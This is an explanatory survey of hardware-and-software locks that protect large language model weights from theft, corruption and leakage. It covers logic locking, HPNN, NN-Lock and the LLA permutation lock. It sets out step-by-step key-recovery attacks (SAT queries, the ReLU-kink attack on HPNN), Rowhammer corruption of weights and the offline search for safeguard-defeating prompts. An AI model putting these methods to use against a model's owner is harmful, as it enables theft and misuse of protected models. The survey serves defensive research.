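# Combined hardware and software protection of generative AI models against theft, corruption and leakage

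## What is protected, and from whom

Combined hardware and software protection of generative AI models is a group of techniques that let a developer keep control of a trained model on machines owned by others. A generative model produces text, images, video or sound in response to a request, using weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the order and shape of the calculations that use them) can run the model. But developers routinely put weights on rented servers, customers' machines and personal devices. The techniques aim to keep outsiders there from using, reading or altering the weights, and each combines a change to the model or its software with a feature of the chip.

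### The weights inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, a proposal for locking generative models to licensed chips, describe the usual design as a stack of blocks. The text enters a block as a matrix X, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D_m numbers in each row. Every block has two modules. In the self-attention module, each token's row takes in information from the rows of other tokens. The feed-forward network (FFN) then treats every row separately, always with the same weights. Its up-projection matrix W_up expands the row from D_m numbers to D_ff, typically 10,000 or more in modern models. A non-linear function σ changes each of those numbers, and the down-projection matrix W_down brings the row back to its former length:

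Y = σ(X W_up) W_down

Meta's Llama models, on which much of the research runs its tests, add a "gate", a second matrix in parallel with the up-projection. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, write this version as

FFN(X) = (SiLU(X W_gate) ⊙ (X W_up)) W_down

where SiLU is a smooth non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Llama-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, has 32 such blocks. The code that runs these formulas is short and often public, so the value lies in the contents of the matrices.

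### What an attacker gains

The weights of a leading model are the product of large amounts of computing power and data, along with improvements in method that the developer may have found at its own expense. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those prices are out of date, but theft is attractive because running a stolen model costs far less than making one. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

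Anyone who has a model's weights can also run it without the developer's oversight. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that users can bypass the safeguards of models with public weights, which makes those safeguards "effectively meaningless". The same is true of stolen weights. Rival developers can also learn from stolen weights, which can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

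### From the owner to the end user

Developers expose their weights for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer without enough data centres rents accelerators, the chips that do a neural network's matrix arithmetic, from a cloud company. A hospital or bank that does not want to send its records to the developer may insist on self-hosting (running the model on its own machines), which gives it the developer's weights. An app that must work offline has to store the weights on the device.

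A company might train a language model, serve it from a rented cloud and license a smaller version for customers' devices. The staff in charge of the model can see and change everything, and some outsiders can get almost as much access. The model runs on frameworks and libraries from other developers, and *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists software bugs and malicious packages that expose the contents of memory, including the model's weights.

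A chip designer draws the accelerator's circuits, often before the model exists, and a foundry manufactures them from the finished layout. Neither needs to handle the model's weights, but either could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that later leaks data or falsifies results. The foundry also sees any secret that forms part of the layout, which is one reason for writing keys into chips after manufacture.

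The cloud host receives the weights themselves. Its administrators control the device drivers and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers), and they have physical access to the hardware. On an unprotected machine they can copy the weights, replace them or alter the answers. Other customers on the same machine have less access, but they can observe performance counters and competition for shared components. Banerjee and colleagues cite attacks that use these observations to recover a model's layer structure or weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also lists other customers, along with the provider and its administrators, among those who can extract model information and influence results.

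Outside the company, the owner of a device that carries the model is in the strongest position to attack it. Banerjee and colleagues rank physical access above every other kind because it permits memory dumps, connections to debug ports and cold-boot attacks, in which the attacker restarts a machine and reads what remains in its memory. The owner can also spend months on the attack, since there is no administrator to notice it.

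The end user of the cloud version sees only prompts and answers, but these are enough for distillation, the training of a new model on another model's outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, China-based AI companies use distillation against US frontier models. Protecting the weights does not prevent this, because customers must still receive answers. At best, it leaves a thief no better off than a customer who sends many queries. A natural way to judge any protection of weights is therefore to compare what a thief gains with the black-box baseline, the quality of the copy that an attacker can build from queries alone.

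Attackers can also combine these positions. In one attack that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a remote user with no access to the hardware sends a prompt that triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated accesses to memory next to the model's weights, which flip bits in the weights through Rowhammer, an electrical disturbance between neighbouring rows of memory cells. Li and colleagues design against end users, cloud hosts and network operators who may be working together.

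### Theft, corruption and leakage

Li and colleagues name three threats: model theft, model corruption and information leakage. Theft is using or copying a model without its owner's permission. It includes an intruder downloading weights from a server and a customer installing a licensed copy on machines the licence does not cover.

Corruption is a change to the weights, the chip or the computation that makes the model behave in ways its owner did not intend. It may degrade the model's answers or install a backdoor, which leaves ordinary behaviour intact until a chosen trigger appears in the input. An attacker can corrupt weights without being able to read them, as the Rowhammer example shows, so a defence that only hides the weights may do nothing against tampering.

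Leakage is the disclosure of secrets while the model is in use. Prompts may contain medical or financial records, and execution times or power traces may reveal facts about the model. The term also covers access to the weights that helps an attacker mount further attacks. Someone with a copy of the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the output, search in private for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and then try it on the owner's public copy. The attacker may also run the stolen copy as a product.

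### Preventing use and proving ownership

Many protections for AI models provide evidence of ownership once a copy has been found, but are not designed to prevent theft, corruption or leakage. A watermark is a hidden signal that the owner places in a model's weights or outputs, and a fingerprint is a characteristic of the model that lets the owner recognise a copy. Such evidence is useful against a company that sells a stolen model openly and that a court can reach. It is much less useful against a thief who runs the model in private, because the owner may never see the outputs needed for a test.

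Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in their survey of image and video models, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*. They class watermarks and fingerprints as attribution, and model locking, which makes a model work properly only with authorisation, as access control. They also report a shortage of proactive model-level defences. Chrapek and colleagues add that many model-side methods need expensive retraining, alter the model's accuracy and leave users' prompts exposed.

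Of the protections, locking goes furthest in preventing someone who has a model from using it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has the architecture and every weight of the locked model, but that the weights are useful only with a secret key held in the chip. They describe the result as "guaranteed security", which is too strong because the evidence comes from experiments with particular attacks.

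### Why software needs help from the chip

The owner of a machine can defeat protection that relies on software alone, such as a program that checks for a licence before loading the model, because the owner controls the operating system the program runs on. The owner can read the program's memory with a debugger, or edit a copy of the program to skip the check. Hiding a password or key in the code only delays the owner, because the program has to load the secret into memory to use it.

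Ordinary encryption has a similar limit. It protects weights on a disk or in transit, so it works well against a network operator who copies the file. But an accelerator cannot compute correctly with weights encrypted this way. Li and colleagues point out that an encrypted model must be decrypted before it runs, which takes time and exposes it to side-channel attacks (attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use). Once decrypted, the weights sit in memory in usable form, where an administrator or device owner can copy them.

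The solution is to put a secret or a step of the calculation where the machine's owner cannot reach it. A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip that the rest of the system relies on without being able to check it. It typically holds a key in a tamper-resistant store that ordinary software cannot read. This lets a processor decrypt weights only inside an isolated area, or an accelerator apply a key without which the model's answers are poor. The root of trust protects only against attacks on the machine, so it does not stop an employee from copying the weights before they are locked or encrypted. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study, counts 38 distinct routes of attack and sets out five security levels for defenders.

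### The cost of homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts its prompt, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and the client decrypts the result. The guarantee is mathematical, so the client does not need to trust the server's hardware.

The difficulty is speed. Current systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and offers only addition, multiplication and rotation of the numbers' positions, so polynomial approximations have to replace functions such as SiLU. A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before a slow operation called bootstrapping has to refresh it. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. They compressed the weights, which would have filled 112 terabytes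 in the encoding CKKS requires, to 982 gigabytes.

Later systems are designed to speed up different parts of the computation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the division of work among several GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how numbers are arranged in ciphertexts. Yu and colleagues worked on the stage after the prompt, in which the model generates its answer token by token. All the times below are for Llama-3-8B, and the B200 and H100 are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs.

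| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt, unencrypted | one B200 | 0.02 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt, encrypted | one B200 | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt, encrypted | eight B200s | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt, encrypted | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt, encrypted | one H100 | 94.5 s |
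| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt, encrypted | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Yu and colleagues | each token of the answer, encrypted | GPU | under 100 s |

On a single B200, encryption makes the work about 12,000 times slower. Chrapek et al. cited a similar overhead, of up to 10,000 times, when they judged the method impractical for language models. Running times are falling quickly. You et al. report 94.5 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for Cerium on one H100, although the two systems use different algorithms. The shorter time is still about 3,000 times the unencrypted time on that chip, and at 100 seconds a token, a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours. Jayashankar et al. recommend the method for offline work such as document review, where delay matters less than confidentiality.

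A more basic problem for a model's owner is that these systems encrypt the prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building encrypted neural networks, mentions encrypted weights as a possible extension. Every multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts instead of one, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that such multiplications require substantially more computation. The times in the table are therefore too low for a developer who wants to hide weights from a cloud host. Encrypting the weights would also not protect them against corruption, because homomorphic encryption by itself does not ensure that the server performed the right calculation.

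## Locking a neural network to a secret key: the first methods

Model locking grew out of logic locking, a technique for stopping chip foundries from copying the circuits they manufacture. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced logic locking in 2008, according to *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, a web post about a later attack on it. The designer adds inputs and gates to a circuit so that it works correctly only when the added inputs receive the right key. The foundry makes the chips without knowing the key, and the designer writes it into them afterwards. Any surplus chips the foundry makes to sell for itself will not work unless it finds out the key.

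### Locking a circuit and recovering its key

In the simplest version, the designer cuts a wire and inserts an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning*, describe a wire that carries a bit x into such a gate, whose other input is a key bit k. If k is 0, x passes through unchanged. If k is 1, the gate inverts x, and the rest of the circuit receives the wrong value. An XNOR gate does the reverse, so its correct key bit is 1. Designers used simple gates like these because a full cipher would take up too much of the chip.

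Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed how to recover such keys with a satisfiability (SAT) solver. This is a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The attacker needs the design of the locked circuit and an oracle, which here is a working chip bought on the open market. Li (2023), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*, sets out the steps:

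1. The attacker writes two copies of the locked circuit as one formula, with the same input but separate keys, and asks the solver for an input on which the copies disagree. At least one of the two keys must then be wrong.
2. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The attacker adds the condition that any key must produce this output. This rules out every key that fails on the input, including keys the solver never tried.
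4. The attacker repeats the process until the solver can find no more such inputs. All the remaining keys now behave identically, so any of them unlocks the circuit.

A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, but one query can eliminate a large share of them. The 2015 attack decrypted many circuits, including some in which locking had increased the chip area by 50%.

### Why resistant locks do little damage

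Later designs tried to limit how much each query reveals about the key. SARLock makes each wrong key fail on a single input. Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Late Breaking Results*, illustrate this with a circuit with three input bits and three key bits. The correct key is 101, and each of the other seven keys gives a wrong output for one of the eight inputs. Each query therefore eliminates only one key, and the number of queries roughly doubles with each added key bit. The SAT attack needed 14 queries for a 4-bit key, 255 for 8 bits and 4,095 for 12 bits.

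The drawback is that a circuit with the wrong key works almost perfectly. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) proves that this trade-off applies to every logic locking scheme. A table of wrong-key errors has a row for each input, a column for each wrong key, and a mark wherever that key causes an error. The fraction of cells that are marked, e_w, is both the average share of inputs that a wrong key corrupts and the average share of wrong keys that an input exposes. If the attacker's inputs are typical, the attack needs at least about 1/e_w of them. To force an attacker to make a billion queries, the designer has to accept wrong keys that corrupt only about one input in a billion.

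An attacker can then settle for an approximate key, as in the AppSAT attack described in *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019). Several wrong keys used together may also replace the right one. In the three-bit example, the key 100 works for every input that begins with 0, and another wrong key works for every input that begins with 1. Hu and colleagues add a switch that chooses between two such keys. An attacker can also try to remove the lock. Sisejkovic and colleagues report that GNNUnlock, a neural network that recognises locking gates from the surrounding circuit, did this with 100% success on three SAT-resistant designs. Locking can even help an attacker. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) proposes that a foundry may be able to use wrong keys as a backdoor.

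A lock on a neural network has to make wrong keys severely damage its output, because the network makes mistakes anyway and a copy that gives nearly all the same answers is worth nearly as much as the original. In some circuits, by contrast, one wrong output in a billion is a serious fault. The circuit locks that do severe damage under wrong keys are also the easiest for the SAT attack to break.

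### HPNN: training a network under a key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, applied locking to neurons. Their method is called Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total, its pre-activation value, through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. HPNN uses a key bit K, either 0 or 1, to decide whether the pre-activation value z changes sign first:

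z = (−1)^K (Ax + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, A the neuron's weights and b the constant. The owner chooses a secret key, selects some of the neurons in the hidden layers (those between input and output), and assigns each one a bit of the key. The owner then trains the network with the sign changes in place, so that the weights adapt to them. After training, the owner can publish the weights, because only a chip with the key will apply the right sign changes.

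Suppose Ax + b is −3 for a neuron whose key bit is 1. A licensed chip changes this to 3, and ReLU passes 3 to the next layer. A chip without the key leaves it at −3, and ReLU passes on 0. Such errors in many neurons can add up to a wrong answer. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by 73.22 to 80.17% without the key, depending on the network and the data.

They also reported that HPNN resists fine-tuning, in which a thief continues to train the locked weights on a small set of examples. According to *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning with 10% of the training data still reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These figures are best compared with the accuracy of a new network trained on the same 10%, since a thief with that much data could train one without stealing anything.

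*RBNN* (2021), which proposes a different lock, points out that HPNN requires the owner to know the key during training and the device to have secure storage for it, which many cheaper devices lack. Because training ties the weights to one key, every licensed chip has to apply that same key unless the owner trains a separate model for each customer.

### NN-Lock: scrambling the finished weights

Alam and colleagues avoided training under a key. Their method, which they later extended under the name NN-Lock, scrambles the weights of a finished model with components of AES, a standard cipher. From one master key it derives a separate key k for each weight w, and computes

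w′ = S[w ⊕ k]

where ⊕ is a bit-by-bit XOR and S is a fixed table that substitutes one pattern of bits for another. To run the model, the device reverses the process with w = S⁻¹[w′] ⊕ k.

The experiments used three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million parameters. The correct key restored the original accuracy exactly. Wrong keys gave average accuracies between 9.67% and 10.47%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Fine-tuning on 10% of the training data did not raise accuracy above guessing. The method therefore resisted fine-tuning much better than HPNN, presumably because scrambling every weight leaves further training little useful to start from.

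Alam and colleagues say that the unlocked model never remains in memory, because the device unlocks the weights again for every query. But they ran their tests in software on an ordinary Intel processor, whose owner could read the weights as the program unlocked them. The method needs an accelerator that unlocks each weight just before using it. The 2021 paper *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* combined similar keyed scrambling with memory encryption for the neural processors in phones.

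### The 2024 attack on HPNN

In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and two colleagues recovered complete HPNN keys. All four later took part in the LLA proposal. Their attacker has the architecture and all the published weights, can send any input to a licensed chip and read the numbers it outputs, and needs no training data. The attack exploits the shape of ReLU and works through the network one layer at a time. A SAT solver cannot handle the whole network at once, because a network's arithmetic on real numbers does not translate into true-or-false formulas as gates do.

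ReLU has a kink at z = 0. On one side of it the neuron's output varies with z, and on the other side the output stays at zero. Changing the sign of z swaps the two sides but leaves the kink where it was. The attacker can therefore work out from the published weights which inputs put a neuron at its kink, and then use the licensed chip to find out which side is active. For a neuron j, with the key bits of all earlier layers already known, the algebraic part works like this:

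1. The attacker picks a random line through the space of possible inputs, finds two points on it where z has opposite signs, and narrows the gap until it reaches an input x° where z = 0.
2. Close to x°, the network up to this layer behaves like a single matrix Â. The attacker solves Âv = e_j, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A small step in the direction v changes z for neuron j and for no other neuron in the layer.
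3. The attacker queries the chip at x°, at x° + εv and at x° − εv, where ε is a very small number. If the output changes at x° + εv, the key bit is 0. If it changes at x° − εv, the key bit is 1.

Sometimes no suitable v exists, for example when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. The attack then learns the missing bits by training. It replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, keeps the weights fixed, and trains those numbers until the copy's outputs match the chip's on random inputs. A positive number becomes key bit 0 and a negative one becomes 1.

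Learned bits may be wrong, and a single error can ruin the work on later layers, so the attack checks each layer before going on. The kinks of the next layer depend on all the bits found so far, so the attacker calculates where they should be and queries the chip around each predicted point. If the bits are right, most of the predicted kinks appear in the chip's outputs. If not, the attack flips the least certain bits, first one at a time and then in combinations, until the layer passes. After the last hidden layer, the attacker can instead compare the copy's outputs with the chip's.

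Li and colleagues tested four networks with three key lengths each, on a workstation with one GPU, and recovered every key bit in all twelve cases. MLP, a plain network with two hidden layers, and LeNet, an early image network, classify handwritten digits. An 18-layer ResNet and a 12-block vision transformer classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the results for the longest key on each network.

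| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with right key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Key bits found by learning alone | Time for full attack | Queries for full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10 s | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 21 min | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 1 h 52 min | 95,808 |

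For comparison, the best method Li and colleagues cite for reconstructing weights from queries alone needs more than two million queries to recover part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons. Recovering the key to the MLP, which has 320 hidden neurons, took 444 queries. Having the published weights therefore gave the thief a large advantage over an attacker who can only query the model.

The thief did not need the key to use the two larger networks. Random wrong keys lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on ResNet and 0.9 on the vision transformer, far less than the drops Chakraborty and colleagues reported. The damage depends on how much of the network the key controls. LeNet's accuracy was 86.7% with wrong 32-bit keys but only 16.4% with wrong 128-bit keys. A longer key would probably have lowered the larger networks' accuracy more.

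All four networks tested in the attack used ReLU, which the researchers substituted for the vision transformer's usual function. The SiLU function in Llama models has no kink, so the algebraic part of the attack would not carry over unchanged. The attack also relies on very small changes to the input, which are possible with a pixel's brightness but not with typed text. Li and colleagues argue that it extends to other ways of placing key bits in ReLU networks, but they tested it only on HPNN. They suggested putting the key bits in the accelerator's computing units, where each bit could affect more of the output.

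A simpler attack more recently defeated a different kind of lock. This lock protects a binary neural network, whose weights take only two values, by using each key bit to decide whether to swap columns of a weight matrix. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack that tries both values of each bit and keeps the one that gives slightly better accuracy. Each bit affects accuracy on its own, so the attacker doesn't have to search through combinations of bits. The attack recovered 85% of the key in a couple of minutes and produced a model with up to 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original.

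### Why large generative models are harder to lock

HPNN is designed for networks that classify inputs. It suits large language models poorly, partly because the owner has to choose the key before an expensive training run and cannot lock a model that is already trained. NN-Lock works on trained models, but it scrambles every weight. If the chip does not keep the unlocked weights in memory, it has to unlock about eight billion of them for each token Llama-3-8B generates. In the LLA paper, Li and colleagues add that it is unclear how general-purpose AI hardware would run a model locked by either method.

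Large models also tolerate extensive damage. Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing 25% of the layers of Llama2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, caused only a slight drop in performance. Another study found that over 95% of the FFN neurons in OPT-175B, an older model from Meta, are inactive when it runs. This second finding is weaker evidence against HPNN in particular, because changing the sign of an inactive ReLU neuron switches it on. The results for ResNet and the vision transformer are more direct evidence that a few hundred key bits on randomly chosen neurons may do almost nothing to a large network. LLA therefore targets neurons tied to outliers, the few abnormally large values on which a model's performance depends heavily.

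### Locks that use software alone

Some locks need no special chip. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) trained a model on images after shuffling the pixels within blocks of each image according to a secret key. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes "soft" locks, which tie a model to a type of device without relying on a hardware root of trust. These locks make the model slower or less accurate on other types of device, but do not fully prevent it from running.

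*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses part of the model as the key. Its method, AdaLoc, finds a small set of weights that strongly affect the output, records their positions and values, and sets them to zero in the released copy. An authorised user restores the missing values. This works on models that are already trained, and the owner can update a model by changing only the withheld weights, so customers can keep their copy of the rest. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 1.02%, about the same as guessing. Earlier key-based locks left unauthorised users with up to 87.01% accuracy. The tests covered image classifiers and fairly small language models such as BERT, not large generative models.

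Once unlocked, however, the complete model is as exposed in memory as decrypted weights are. Wang and colleagues leave it to trusted hardware to store and release the key, including trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate code and data from the rest of a machine. With HPNN, by contrast, the weights in memory stay locked even while the model runs, because the chip applies the key during the calculation.

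## How LLA locks a language model to an accelerator

Li and colleagues at Northwestern University presented LLA at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Unlike HPNN, LLA works on a finished model without further training. The owner rewrites the weights of one transformer block so that they give the right result only when some of the numbers inside the block arrive in a secret order. A licensed accelerator stores that order as a key and puts the numbers in that order each time it runs the block. On any other chip, the numbers arrive in the wrong order and the model gives poor answers.

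### What the attacker can and cannot do

Under LLA's threat model, the attacker has the locked model and a small part of the training data. The attacker can also send any input to an oracle, which may be the owner's cloud service or a licensed chip, and read its scores for every possible next token. The attacker may aim to find the key, make the model work without it, or study the weights for a further attack.

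Li and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read or probe the key inside the chip, and cannot run an unauthorised model on the chip. The second assumption matters as much as the first, because an attacker who could load their own weights could send 16 different numbers through the locking circuit and learn how it rearranges them from the order in which they came out. The locking circuit only rearranges numbers, so another part of the chip must check which model is running.

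### Outliers in language models

The outliers that LLA targets are easiest to see in the hidden state, the row of numbers that represents a token as it moves through the model. Each block adds its output to this row and passes the total on. Each position in the row is a feature.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the hidden states of several models. In one hidden state from Llama 2 7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 numbers were this extreme. These extreme values always appeared in the same two features, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

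The researchers then set these four outliers to zero in the block where they first appeared. Average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values made no difference. A lock that stops the outliers from forming should therefore severely reduce the model's accuracy.

In another test, the researchers replaced the four numbers with their averages over 100 texts, and accuracy stayed at 68.94%. The outliers act as constants that barely depend on the input. A thief might therefore get around LLA by switching off the locked neurons and adding the constants by hand. The thief would have to work out the constants, and would also lose whatever else those neurons contribute. Li and colleagues do not report testing this.

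The outliers start in the FFN of an early block. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that they rise sharply there, stay nearly constant through the middle of the model, and disappear near the end, when late blocks add values of the opposite sign. The rise came in the second transformer block of Llama 2 7B and the seventh of Qwen3 8B. Middle blocks typically added values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the outliers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that outliers emerge abruptly in one layer.

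Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to individual FFN neurons. A neuron here is one of the D_ff numbers between the up-projection and the down-projection, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. The researchers found that a single feature of the FFN's input acts as a trigger. When its value x is large enough, the FFN's output is approximately

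y ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is the direction in which neuron j pushes the output and α_j is the strength of the push. Only a few of the α_j are large. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 8,192 neurons in each FFN, a single neuron accounted for 99.98% of the sum of the squared strengths.

| Model | Block where outliers emerge | Neurons mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2nd | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2nd | 2 |
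| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2nd | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2nd | 2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3rd | 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5th | 2 |

The counts in the last column cannot exceed three because Mao and colleagues considered only the three strongest neurons in each model. Even so, the results suggest that a very small part of one block creates the outliers that the rest of the model depends on.

Future models may not have the outliers that LLA exploits. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changes to the architecture can suppress them without harming the model's ability to predict text. Developers have a reason to make such changes, since outliers make a model harder to compress.

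### Choosing the block and the neurons

LLA locks the first block in which outliers emerge. Li and colleagues explain that outliers stay in the same features from one block to the next, so if a later block were locked instead, an attacker could learn about it from the unlocked blocks before it. A later block would also be a poor choice to lock because the outliers would already be in the hidden state when it ran. The locked block was the first block in one of their four test models and the second in the other three.

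To find the outlier features, the owner runs a batch of randomly generated inputs through the model. For each feature i of the FFN's output, the owner calculates the average magnitude ȳ_i. The selected features are those whose average is more than τ times the mean μ_y over all features:

O_f = { i : ȳ_i > τ μ_y }

Li and colleagues set τ to 5 and suggest higher values for larger models. Averaging over tokens does not hide an outlier that occurs at only one token, because a value of 2,600 at one token in a hundred raises the feature's average by 26.

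The owner then works backwards from these features to the neurons that feed them. Neuron j receives the score

s_j = Σ_{i ∈ O_f} |W_down[j, i]| · ū_j

where W_down[j, i] is the weight from neuron j to feature i, and ū_j is the neuron's average magnitude after the non-linear function. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 3 leading to the only outlier feature. If their average magnitudes are 10 and 0.5, their scores are 30 and 1.5. The owner protects the n neurons with the highest scores. In the experiments, n ranged from 256 to 8,192.

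It makes sense for the score to include the neuron's activity as well as its weights, because the largest weights are not always the important ones. Li and colleagues cite a study of Llama-7B in which suppressing six outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that a few weights are critical in the OLMo models, but found two models in which removing the largest weights had no effect. It concluded that a weight's importance depends on the outlier activations in each model family.

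### Reordering, rotation and the key

If only a few neurons matter, a lock that only reorders the protected neurons is weak. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could change each neuron in turn, find the few that affect the output, and then try every order of those few. The attacker might not even need to search. If a single neuron in a group of 16 creates most of the outlier, about one random key in 16 would leave that neuron in its correct place.

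LLA therefore mixes the protected neurons together before reordering them, so that each number it reorders carries part of the outlier. It mixes them using orthogonal matrices. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix M and then by its transpose Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns exchanged) restores the original numbers, because M Mᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. LLA builds three orthogonal matrices.

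P is a permutation matrix, which reorders numbers without changing their values. It moves the n protected neurons to the front of the FFN's intermediate layer.

R is a rotation that mixes the first n numbers and leaves the others alone:

R = [ H 0 ; 0 I ]

The semicolon separates the upper and lower rows of the matrix. H is a randomised Hadamard matrix. An ordinary Hadamard matrix contains only 1s and −1s, and its rows are at right angles to one another. The owner divides it by √n to make it orthogonal, then multiplies each column by a random sign. After this rotation, each of the n numbers is a sum of all the original ones with equal weight and varying signs, so one huge value is spread out into many moderate ones.

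The rotation comes from work on quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Outliers make this difficult because a format with few bits cannot represent both huge and ordinary values accurately. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the numbers just before the down-projection and merges the reverse rotation into the down-projection's weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged. LLA does the same to the protected neurons, but inserts a secret reordering between the rotation and its reverse.

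K, the key matrix, performs that reordering:

K = [ G 0 ; 0 I ]

G is another permutation matrix. It moves numbers only within groups of m neighbours (16 by default), because small groups need simpler circuits.

Adding these matrices and their transposes to the FFN gives

Y = σ(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down)

The output Y is the same as before. K cancels Kᵀ, and R then cancels Rᵀ. P can move outside σ because σ acts on each number separately, and P then cancels Pᵀ.

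The owner multiplies out the brackets in advance and releases two altered weight matrices, W̃_up = W_up P and W̃_down = Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down. When the model runs, the chip calculates

Y = σ(X W̃_up) R K W̃_down

| Factor | Effect | Where it is applied |
|---|---|---|
| P | moves protected neurons to the front | in the released up-projection |
| R | mixes the protected neurons' values | by the accelerator at run time |
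| K | puts the mixed values in the secret order | by the locking module at run time |
| Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ | reverses the three steps above | in the released down-projection |

The owner cannot merge R into the up-projection because σ comes between them, and mixing numbers before σ gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. R and K must also remain separate, since anyone with R could work out K from their product. For the gated FFN in Llama models, P goes into both the gate and the up-projection, and R and K follow the multiplication of the two results:

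Y = ((σ(X W_gate P)) ⊙ (X W_up P)) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down)

Locking a model therefore takes a few matrix multiplications. The owner could prepare a copy for a different key by recalculating one down-projection matrix. Li and colleagues describe a chip with a key as a licence for all of the owner's present and future models.

The protection depends on keeping the key K secret. An attacker who knows K can multiply W̃_down by K once to remove Kᵀ from the weights, then run the model on any accelerator.

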